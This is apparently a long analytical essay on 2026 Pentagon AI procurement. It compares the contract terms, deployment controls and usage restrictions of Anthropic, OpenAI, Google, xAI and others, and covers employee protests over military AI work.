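Sellers often restrict how ordinary products are used. A truck maker states a maximum load and may reject a warranty claim from an owner who exceeded it. A software licence caps the number of users. Federal buyers routinely accept such terms without calling them a veto over the government. GSA's standard contracts typically include the vendor's own licence, as Wiley points out in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

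Most conditions that sellers attach to military equipment, however, don't restrict what the buyer uses it for. An army can use a truck in any war, and if it overloads the truck, it loses the warranty but keeps the truck. A customer that breaks an AI company's usage policy has breached the contract and may lose the product. AI is also used in more of the buyer's work, so one clause can affect intelligence, logistics and targeting together. Unlike a truck, an AI system can also stop partway through a task because it has classified the request as prohibited.

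Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare is a lot like a truck maker's load limit, a warning that the product isn't built for the job. The Pentagon could respond as a truck buyer would, by accepting the risk and giving up any claim against the maker. The ban on mass surveillance is different because Anthropic objects to the purpose, so the ban would apply even if the model did the work perfectly. The Pentagon's complaint that a private company is making public policy is strongest here. How far that complaint succeeds depends on whether surveillance law is good enough to be the only limit.

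### Voters and secret uses

The democratic argument works only if voters can find out what their government did, and often they can't. Hegseth's memorandum refers to further AI projects in a classified annex, the Pentagon's contract notices omit the terms of use, and The Intercept had to sue for its records. Voters who don't know that an agency used a model to analyze purchased location data can't punish anyone for it.

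That leaves oversight to people with access to secrets, mainly congressional committees, inspectors general and sometimes judges. They can hold the government accountable by demanding documents and testimony, but this accountability is weaker than Thayer's appeal to the American people implies, and it depends on someone knowing which use to ask about.

Even when military use is secret, a committee that can demand the records is better placed to judge it than a company that can't see how its system is used. Voters can't remove Anthropic's executives, and Amodei did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the Minab strike.

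A vendor's terms can still help voters before any secret use takes place. Voters learn from a published prohibition what the government has agreed not to do with a product, and they learn from a public fight over removing it that the government wants the option. Americans learned what the Pentagon wanted from Claude largely because Anthropic refused and the two sides argued publicly.

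## Accepting lawful use while controlling deployment: OpenAI, Google and others

On 27 February 2026, hours after Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks for "all lawful purposes." Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's worries about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But OpenAI relied on controlling how its models run and on a contract that refers to existing law, rather than asking for a right to forbid lawful uses.

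OpenAI had already tried a simpler version of this on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its staff. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the company accepted "all lawful uses" there after months of deliberation over whether its employees would tolerate it. It then supplied the public version of ChatGPT with the standard guardrails. Google and xAI had accepted the term earlier and had also removed some of their models' restrictions. OpenAI could no longer forbid a lawful use by contract, but its model might still refuse the request.

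### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted on 28 February, lists three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system. OpenAI also published two paragraphs of the contract, which are narrower than the list.

Under those paragraphs, the model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also may not take over other high-stakes decisions that require human approval under the same rules. In intelligence work, the Pentagon must handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, and with the listed statutes, orders and directives. The contract prohibits "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. It also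 prohibits use for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which generally keeps the military out of civilian policing, and other laws allow it.

Critics quickly noticed that "private information" might not include data that anyone can buy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that the Pentagon could then have used location, web-browsing and financial records from data brokers. Altman went back to Emil Michael to rework the contract, and on 2 March OpenAI published two more sentences. In one, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. In the other, the Pentagon "understands" this limit to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data it has bought. Altman admitted that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy."

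OpenAI had therefore obtained explicit wording about the practice that Amodei considers legal and dangerous. In one respect this wording is better drafted than a ban on "mass surveillance", because it mentions purchased data and doesn't require anyone to decide how many people must be watched before surveillance counts as "mass". A Pentagon official told Axios that the new wording showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place." That may be true, and the Pentagon may have objected only to Anthropic's insistence on deciding what the limit meant. It may also have accepted OpenAI's wording because it was less restrictive.

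OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services. OpenAI has not published a clause saying this, and The Intercept (2026) noted that the promise might not be in the contract. OpenAI's page states that serving those agencies would require "a new agreement", while Altman wrote of "a follow-on modification" to the existing one, which sounds easier to arrange. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national-security partnerships, told a critic online that she had no obligation to share contract language and that she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place."

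It is also unclear where the exclusion ends. Mulligan told a colleague that the contract does not cover intelligence work under Title 50, the part of American law that governs most intelligence gathering and covert action. Fortune (2026) explained in March that only some of the Defense Intelligence Agency's work falls under Title 50, so excluding an agency is a different promise from excluding a legal category of work. Neither promise clearly covers the intelligence staff of an ordinary military command. OpenAI has a separate $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, according to Poulson. Cyber Command is a military command, but it works closely with the NSA.

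### The case for controlling the system

OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but it argues that its agreement protects its limits better than Anthropic's did because it controls deployment. A contractual prohibition helps a vendor only after the vendor discovers a breach, while a filter can block a request before the model answers. OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, it operates and updates the classifiers that check requests, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved. It says it will not supply a version with "guardrails off" or put a model on edge devices, meaning computers in the field such as one aboard a drone. According to OpenAI, this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

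This is a strong reply to Anthropic, which had stricter contract terms but could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. If an officer had used Claude to profile thousands of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from press reports.

OpenAI's comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic's deployment also had classifiers and company engineers on site, as well as written prohibitions, as the blogger thezvi points out in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. But Anthropic could not read the classifiers' scores or use them to interrupt a request, so OpenAI's real advantage would be the ability to read its own monitors' output and act on it. OpenAI's announcement doesn't establish whether this is technically possible on a classified network.

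OpenAI's case also rests on the engineers it agreed to embed with the military. An engineer working beside officers could warn them that the model invents names when it summarises intercepted messages, and they might stop using it for that task without anyone invoking a contract. Records that Biddle obtained confirm the agreement and show that the engineers may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. But their job under the contract is to help government staff install and use the system. They may improve how the Pentagon uses it, but no public wording lets them stop a use they think is wrong, and Altman told employees, in remarks that Tillipman quotes, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

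This kind of influence predates the February deal. Under all four of the Pentagon's 2025 prototype agreements, including Anthropic's, the companies are to receive briefings on military missions and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. The agreements also call for them to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Biddle that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should do the work.

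Another argument for taking part is that if OpenAI stays out, the Pentagon will use a model from a company that imposes fewer limits. Some OpenAI employees gave this reason for the company to join GenAI.mil, where they did not want to give xAI's model, Grok, an advantage. The argument is sound only if OpenAI's controls prevent uses that xAI's would allow, and nobody outside the two companies and the government has evidence on whether they do.

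### A filter that blocks a lawful request

The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI claims full discretion over the models' filters. Tillipman asks which provision prevails when a filter blocks a lawful use, and the published clauses don't specify.

If OpenAI wins, the Pentagon has given it much the same power that Hegseth refused to give Anthropic, in a more immediate form. If the Pentagon wins, OpenAI can refuse only requests that were already unlawful, plus any others the Pentagon lets it refuse. Hegseth's January order to avoid models with constraints on lawful use and Altman's remarks both suggest the second outcome. Altman told employees he hoped that OpenAI would have the best models and that this would keep the government willing to work with it "even if our safety stack annoys them." OpenAI could lose that bargaining power if a competitor built a better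 model. Altman also expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want."

The Pentagon has at least tried to reduce refusals. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in one version of the contract. OpenAI and the Pentagon said that version was a draft. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon proposed the language, OpenAI rejected it, and the final agreement leaves it out.

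The records don't fully support OpenAI's account. Biddle had asked only for executed contracts, and none of the papers he received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version in question was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. A separate document, which both parties signed on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to a contract version with the same number. A clerical mix-up could explain all of this. If OpenAI's account is right, the episode is good evidence for its position, because a vendor that accepted all lawful uses was still able to refuse a demand about its model's behaviour.

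The amendment of 27 February also contains a section headed "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. It may contain the powers that OpenAI describes. Biddle found no such section in the earlier Google and xAI papers, but he was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, so this is weak evidence that the two companies lack one.

### "Where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control"

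OpenAI's contract bars the Pentagon from letting the model direct a weapon independently, but only where another rule already requires human control. The Pentagon would be breaking that rule anyway, so the clause only lets OpenAI complain of a breach of contract as well.

OpenAI's clause leaves open every case where no rule requires human control, which may be most cases. In a July 2026 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) points out that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. It is hard to think of a planned weapon that the clause would clearly forbid and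 that the Pentagon could otherwise build.

The word "independently" narrows the clause further, because the model isn't acting independently if an officer approves each target, however quickly. The restriction on other high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, since it applies only where existing rules already require a person's approval. Yet OpenAI's public list describes both restrictions as outright bans, and OpenAI spokesman Nate Evans told Biddle in September that the signed agreement reflects them.

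OpenAI's better reply is that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on board, which a cloud-only contract does not provide. The lack of an onboard model is a real obstacle for a drone that has to keep working after the enemy jams its radio link. It is less of an obstacle when a model in a data centre chooses targets and sends them over a network to connected weapons. OpenAI says it is "confident" that its models cannot power autonomous weapons, but for connected weapons that confidence has to come from its filters and staff, because the cloud limit doesn't help.

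### "Consistent with applicable laws"

OpenAI's March sentence on surveillance opens with these words, followed by a list that includes the Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Tillipman sees two ways to read the opening words. They might reinforce the ban, so that the Pentagon must obey the law and also refrain from domestic surveillance, or they might limit the ban to surveillance that the law already forbids. She thinks the rest of the published language favours the second reading, because OpenAI defines its limits throughout by pointing to rules that the government interprets.

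On that reading, the sentence adds almost nothing, and the listed laws have permitted a great deal. Tech Policy Press notes that the government used a provision of FISA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade.

The sentence on purchased data is the best argument for OpenAI's reading. Agencies can generally buy such data legally, so if the Pentagon could do anything lawful with it, there would be no reason to mention it in a prohibition. Judges usually avoid readings that leave a sentence with no effect. The argument is weaker because the sentence records what the Pentagon "understands" the limit to mean. A direct prohibition would have been harder to dispute, and it would have been easy to write.

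The February paragraph on intelligence has a similar problem because it bars only "unconstrained" monitoring. A programme with some constraints, such as a supervisor's sign-off and a limit on how long analysts keep the results, might be allowed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calls such terms "weasel words" that let the government publicly commit to a limit while keeping its flexibility.

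### "Intentionally"

An analyst who asks the model to use purchased phone-location data to work out where a named American sleeps is acting intentionally on any ordinary reading of the word. The March wording is useful because it forbids this.

But suppose the analyst asks for everyone who has been in contact with a suspect in Karachi, and the answer includes profiles of forty people in Ohio. The analyst did not set out to watch Americans, so intelligence agencies call this incidental collection, and their existing rules often let them keep what they find. Tillipman argues that the contract needs either a definition of domestic surveillance that covers such foreseeable results or a procedure for handling them. Without one, she warns, the word "intentionally" "may swallow the prohibition." The sentence on purchased data doesn't help, because it covers only "deliberate" tracking.

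The word also makes OpenAI's filters less useful. A classifier can recognise a request for somebody's home address but can't easily determine why the analyst wants it, and under this clause, whether the Pentagon has broken the contract may depend on that reason.

### If the law or the policy changes

OpenAI says the contract ties the Pentagon to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the contract's limits would stay the same if those rules were later loosened. Parties can agree to this, but they have to write it into the contract. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that OpenAI's national-security lead said the company had intended "lawful" to mean lawful at the time of signing. The post replies that contracts don't usually work that way, and that the Pentagon can change its own policies at any time.

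The published text gives OpenAI limited support. It cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The words about human control refer to "Department policy" with no date. For statutes, the text gives the year Congress passed them, such as 1978 for FISA, but Congress has amended these laws many times since, so the year doesn't identify a version. Another clause in the contract could fix the versions of all these laws and policies, and OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the contract.

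OpenAI's remedy for a breach is to end the contract. OpenAI did not identify the kind of contract when it announced the deal, but Biddle's records indicate that the February deal amended the 2025 prototype agreement. That agreement was an "other transaction", so OpenAI can leave on whatever terms it negotiated, which are not public. It would also have to be fairly sure of its reading of words like "intentionally" before ending the contract with the Pentagon during a war.

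Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* concludes that the published language does not meaningfully restrict surveillance or autonomous weapons. It adds that no contract was going to stop a government from misusing AI, and that Congress would have to do so. The first conclusion is nearly right about weapons but too harsh about surveillance, because the sentence on purchased data gives a cautious Pentagon lawyer a reason to refuse a request. That benefit is modest, but contracts often work this way, and the lawyer can refuse even if OpenAI never learns of the request.

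### Google and xAI

Google reached a classified agreement in late April 2026. Neither side has published it, and most of what outsiders know comes from a report in The Information, a technology publication. The Pentagon may use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose." According to Tom's Hardware, the agreement says the Pentagon should not use the system for mass surveillance of Americans or to run autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control." eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* quotes a phrase showing that the limit on weapons covers target selection, which OpenAI's published clauses don't mention.

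Google's wording is broader than OpenAI's in one way, since the condition doesn't depend on another rule requiring human control. But "appropriate" is also the key word in the Pentagon's directive, and the Pentagon would presumably give it the same meaning in both places. Google's sentence is also ambiguous. If the words about human oversight apply to both uses, Google accepts mass surveillance of Americans as long as there is appropriate human oversight. A Google spokesperson gave Axios almost the same sentence in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), so the ambiguity isn't just careless reporting.

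The agreement also gives Google no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. This disclaimer alone wouldn't cancel a firm prohibition, because a contract can forbid specific uses without giving the supplier control over the customer's other decisions. But the safety clauses say "should not", which is weaker than "shall not", and legal experts cited by The Decoder consider them non-binding. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, called them "aspirational language with no legal restrictions."

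The larger difference from OpenAI is that Google reportedly has to help change its safety settings and filters at the government's request. OpenAI's case rests on its filters protecting what its contract leaves vague. Unless Google can refuse a particular change, it has given up both contractual and technical control. Google defends the deal by pointing to work such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance, but the terms do not limit the Pentagon to such work.

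Google still chooses its projects. On 11 February it told the government that it was leaving a $100 million prize challenge for voice-controlled drone swarms. It cited a lack of resources, but The Next Web, citing records reviewed by Bloomberg, reports that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Declining a project is a more reliable limit than an ambiguous clause, but it works only when the project has a stated purpose, which a general licence for Gemini lacks.

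xAI accepted the Pentagon's term first and with the least fuss. In mid-February, a senior official said that one company was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", and a source told Axios for *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) that it was xAI. By 23 February, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), xAI had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems. Until then, Claude had been the only model available there.

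xAI may have kept some limits. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, wrote that both xAI's and OpenAI's contracts refer to existing legal authorities and include "mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms." Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reports that he also said Anthropic had rejected the same compromise. If he is right, OpenAI's contract may differ from xAI's less than OpenAI's comparisons suggest. But the two companies could have agreed on very different mechanisms, and xAI hasn't described its own.

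### The eight agreements of 1 May 2026

On 1 May, the Pentagon made any lawful use the norm for AI suppliers to its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies, whose products the Pentagon may use on those networks "for lawful operational use." The companies are Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon Web Services, Reflection, NVIDIA and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The announcement mentions no prohibited uses. It praises developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities", which reads like a comment on Anthropic, which is not among the eight companies.

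Accepting lawful use means something different for each of these companies because their products differ. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run data centres in which other companies' models can operate, and NVIDIA is best known for its chips. Reflection is a start-up that builds open-source AI, according to DW. If it hands over an open-weight model, it will not be able to adjust filters or close the user's account. Warren asks in her letter why the Pentagon chose Reflection when it had not yet released a model.

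Fortune (2026) reported in May that NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's, but nobody has published the wording. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was unclear how the Pentagon planned to use the new tools. Warren asked Hegseth for the full contracts by 20 July. She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and whether OpenAI's contract language had changed between 28 February and May. The last question matters because everything OpenAI has published about its contract predates the May agreement. In September, Evans said only that the company's restrictions were in the signed agreement.

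In the table below, "published" means the vendor or the government released the wording or made the claim itself. "Court" marks findings from Anthropic's lawsuit in California. "Reported" means the information comes from journalists, commentators or an official's remarks.

| Vendor | Prohibited uses | Deployment controls | Visibility | Right to withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the break | Published: mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare | Court: cannot alter or shut down Claude once it is in place. Reported: classifiers and engineers on site (thezvi) | Court: cannot read the monitor's scores | Unknown for its Pentagon contract |
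| OpenAI | Published: intentional domestic surveillance, including with bought data; autonomous weapons and high-stakes decisions where existing rules require a human. Published claim, wording unknown: no use by intelligence agencies | Published claim: cloud only, its own filters, cleared staff. The contract's oversight section is blacked out (Biddle) | Published claim: can verify that its limits hold. Unknown: what its staff can see | Published claim: may terminate if the government breaks the terms. Clause unknown |
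| Google | Reported: "should not" be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight | Reported: must help adjust its filters at the government's request (Axios) | Unknown | Reported: no veto over lawful decisions. Right to terminate unknown |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Reported: accepts all lawful use, with references to existing law (Engadget) | Reported: "mutually agreed" safety mechanisms. Details unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
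| NVIDIA, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services | Published: "lawful operational use." Reported: terms similar to Google's (Fortune). Exceptions unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Oracle, Reflection | Published: "lawful operational use." Exceptions unknown | Unknown; none for Reflection once it hands over an open-weight model | Unknown | Unknown |

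## Refusing or leaving military work: employees and human-rights groups

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about which controls a vendor should keep after a sale. Some of the people who build models at those two companies and at Google think that none of these controls is good enough for certain customers, and that a company really controls only whether it sells.

In April 2026, while Google was negotiating its classified agreement with the Pentagon, employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work because harmful uses could otherwise happen "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to Quartz (2026). Their case is stronger because no vendor has shown it can both see and stop a prohibited use on a classified network. A vendor without that ability should sell a general-purpose model only to a customer it trusts.

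Better monitoring would largely answer that argument, but it would not satisfy people who also object to the permitted uses. A contract that reliably kept AI out of autonomous weapons would still let an air force use it to plan strikes, which an engineer may not want to help with. In 2018, Peter Asaro, who writes on the ethics of military robots, questioned whether Google, which knows so much about billions of people worldwide, should help one country dominate the others militarily.

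Refusing all classified work is a blunt rule, since it also excludes translating intercepted messages about a planned attack. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) says he signed the April letter even though he thought it set the wrong limit, because he preferred that to no limit.

### Project Maven in 2018

The dispute over military work goes back to the Pentagon's Project Maven, which Google worked on under a contract worth an estimated $9 million. Google's software was meant to pick out vehicles and other objects in drone footage and track their movements. The technology site Gizmodo revealed the work in March 2018. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reports that Google defended the work as non-offensive.

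In April, employees wrote to Pichai that "Google should not be in the business of war." They demanded that Google cancel Maven, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (letter reproduced in IT-Online, 2018). About 4,000 employees signed the letter, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018). About a dozen employees resigned.

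Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June it published AI principles. It promised not to build weapons whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms.

Staff had got Google out of Maven, but they had won only part of their second demand. Casilli (2018) noted in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* that Google said it would still work with the military. The new principles might not have prohibited Maven, since Google had described that work as non-offensive. But Turner credits the principles with Google's decision later in 2018 to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract.

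### Google drops the pledge, February 2025

Google removed both prohibitions on 4 February 2025, less than seven years after adopting them. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, explained why in a blog post that Computer Weekly quotes. They described a "global competition" for leadership in AI, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", and called for cooperation between companies and governments that share democratic values. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier.

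These are reasons to work with democratic governments, which Google's old principles already allowed. They don't explain why Google had to give up its ban on weapons, unless democracies need its help with weapons in particular. That may be true, but a country could lead in AI without that help.

*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, calls the change a broken promise. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also condemned it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. By Turner's account, Google now proceeds with a project if it judges that the benefits substantially outweigh the harms, and Hassabis has told staff that the principles haven't changed. Turner replies that a principle is a commitment someone makes in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. He adds that Google can't weigh the harms of uses it never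 learns about.

The change is awkward for people who favour refusal, because it shows that a refusal lasts only as long as management wants it to. An earlier promise of this kind had also failed. Turner writes that Google bought DeepMind in 2014 on an explicit promise that nobody would use the lab's AI for military purposes.

### The UN Guiding Principles

Human-rights groups can also appeal to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Google can't rewrite. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They are the most widely accepted account of a company's responsibilities to people its business may harm, though they are not legally binding.

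Under the Principles, a seller should carry out due diligence, which means working out how its products might harm people's rights, acting on the findings, checking whether the action worked, and reporting on it. The seller should begin before signing a contract, because the contract's terms can raise or lower the risk. More severe risks call for more effort, and a mistaken air strike is among the most severe.

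The company's next step depends on its part in the harm. Suppose a vendor tunes a model to rank targets, knowing that the customer bombs apartment blocks without checking who is inside. The vendor is probably contributing to the deaths, so it should stop and help provide a remedy. If the same customer misuses an ordinary translation model, the vendor may be linked to the harm only because it supplied the product. It should then use its leverage (its ability to change what the customer does), perhaps by demanding an audit. If it has too little leverage, it should try to get more, for instance by working with other vendors. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship.

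The company should also consider whom its departure would hurt before leaving, which human-rights specialists call a responsible exit. For example, a vendor might keep a missile-warning system running until a replacement works. It can also end only part of its work, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit.

The Principles cover a company's relationships with state bodies, including military customers. Under them, companies should also respect the law of war in armed conflict. A company's responsibility goes beyond complying with national law, so a vendor can't meet it just by pointing out that its contract allows only lawful uses.

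But the Principles contain no instruction to refuse military work. Under them, a company should try to use its leverage over a customer before ending the relationship, and Anthropic's two prohibitions would count as such an attempt. The Principles support refusal only with the added claim that a vendor can't do due diligence on a classified network because it can't find out what harm its product does there. That claim is convincing for a contract on Google's reported terms. It would be less convincing if an independent inspector with a security clearance could check how the customer used the model, but none of the published terms provide for one.

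### What staff asked for in 2026

Many of the employees who protested in 2026 asked for less than the Maven protesters had. As the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic approached, staff at Google and OpenAI circulated a joint letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February, and Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900 by 10 March. The signers urged their companies to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic refused, which would still have allowed most military sales. Workers and organisers at Amazon, Microsoft and other companies joined the campaign with their own letters, according to HCAMag's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*.

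At DeepMind, Turner instead appealed to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thought Google could ignore a hundred departing engineers but not Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition to Dean. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and a review body for military deals. Management could overrule this body but would have to disclose doing so in a yearly report to AI staff.

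The April letter to Pichai was more demanding. Its signers wanted Google to refuse classified work, disclose its existing Pentagon contracts, and set up a permanent ethics board that included employees. More than 600 people signed, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, according to Citizen Digital's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). A DeepMind researcher told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the number had reached about a thousand by early May, which is still only a quarter of the Maven total.

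Nover's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that about 200 DeepMind workers, 5% of the lab, signed a letter against military contracts in 2024. In May 2026, DeepMind employees in London asked Google to recognise two unions. Middle East Eye reports that 98% voted to unionise, but only members of one of the unions took part. The employees want the US and Israeli militaries to stop using Google's AI. The organisers also want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, according to Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*.

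Other employees resigned. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, left in March. According to Landymore, she accepted that AI has an important role in national security but thought OpenAI had rushed its deal without defining the guardrails. Turner left Google after it signed, as did René Mayrhofer, a director in its Android security team, who said management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).

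Two more DeepMind employees resigned in October. Sofia Liguori, who had worked on AI for electricity grids, objected to any work that helps militaries kill people. She began to doubt the company when she learned of Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Andreas Kirsch objected that Google had too little oversight of how the Pentagon uses its AI, according to BBC interviews reported in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026). Dean also left Google in August, but he went to found a start-up, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), and has not publicly connected his departure to the Pentagon deal.

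### What they got

Google gave its staff none of these limits on the Pentagon agreement. News that it had signed came out on 27 April, the day the letter to Pichai became public. In a memo, management told staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military. Turner had sent his proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy officials, but they never sent him an assessment. Google had already left the drone-swarm challenge before any of the 2026 letters.

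Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that a vote was coming soon. Even if the unions win, British law would require Google to bargain with them only over pay, hours and holiday, so Google would have to agree before they could negotiate over military customers.

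Staff won a small concession on what they can say about Google. Liguori told the BBC that her contract in principle bars her from criticising Google for the rest of her life. After employees challenged this clause, Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

OpenAI conceded more to its critics, adding the two sentences restricting domestic surveillance within days of announcing its deal. Its employees had objected, but so had outside lawyers and customers boycotting ChatGPT, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to staff.

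Google's employees have less power over management than they had in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs have weakened tech workers, and that after Maven Google shut down its internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had used to organise. Maven was also a small contract for a single task, so Google lost little by giving it up. To refuse in 2026, Google would have had to withhold its main AI models from all of the Pentagon's classified work, just after the government had punished Anthropic for holding out.

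The protests may have affected the Pentagon more than Google. Turner quotes a *New York Times* report that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. Their doubts grew when Dean and other Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Their hesitation may have delayed the deal but didn't prevent it.

### Whether another supplier would do the work anyway

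The main objection to refusing is that the military will buy from someone else, who may be less careful. Maven's history supports the first part of this objection. Protests by Google employees got the company out of the programme for a while, but Palantir took over the contract and many other companies contributed. The Pentagon credits Maven with helping to find targets for air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024. In May 2025 it raised the ceiling on its contract for the Maven Smart System to $1.3 billion, more than a hundred times the estimated value of Google's contract.

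There is much less evidence for the second half of the objection. Nobody has shown that Palantir took less care than Google would have, or that Google's engineers would have built a system that made fewer mistakes. The objection also depends on a careful supplier being able to influence how the customer uses the system after the sale. Under its reported terms, Google can take care mostly when training the model.

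Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied it anyway. He thinks if Google had shown some independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. That is possible, but OpenAI signed within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, leaving very little time for one.

Others would refuse even if they were certain someone else would do the work. The Software Ethics Casebook quotes the Maven protesters as writing that "we cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties". Most people accept this reasoning in some cases. For example, a doctor is right to refuse to supervise torture even if the prison has another doctor on call. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility also depends on its own part in a harm, whether or not a competitor would have taken its place.

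The torture comparison works because torture is wrong however carefully someone does it. Most people don't think all military force is wrong in this way, and in their view much of the harm from targeting software comes from its mistakes. If a conscientious engineer refuses the work and their replacement misses an error the engineer would have caught, the refusal harms the people who are bombed. This matters less to an engineer who thinks a particular war is unjust, because more accurate targeting would not make it just. But an engineer whose company has agreed to any lawful use can't choose which wars to support, and these may include wars that haven't started yet.

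## Whether a vendor can see and stop what its customer does

The Google employees who wrote to Pichai in April said that harmful uses could happen without their knowledge or any power to stop them. OpenAI says it can verify how the Pentagon uses its models under its deal. Whether a vendor can see or stop a use in a given sale depends on where the model runs, who can read the logs and what the contract permits. Seeing a use and stopping it are separate abilities. Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit in 2025 without reading any of its files. Anthropic could neither watch nor interrupt the Pentagon's use of Claude.

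### One request on a classified network

Suppose an analyst at a military headquarters wants to know who a suspect has been in contact with. She uses an integrator's product, similar to Maven, that uses Claude Gov in the background. How the real system works is largely secret, so parts of what follows describe how such software is usually built.

A military user logs in on a government computer and types a question to Anthropic's model. The government controls her account and would normally record who logged in and when, but Anthropic doesn't know that she is a user. Her commander can forbid the query, and an administrator can remove her access.

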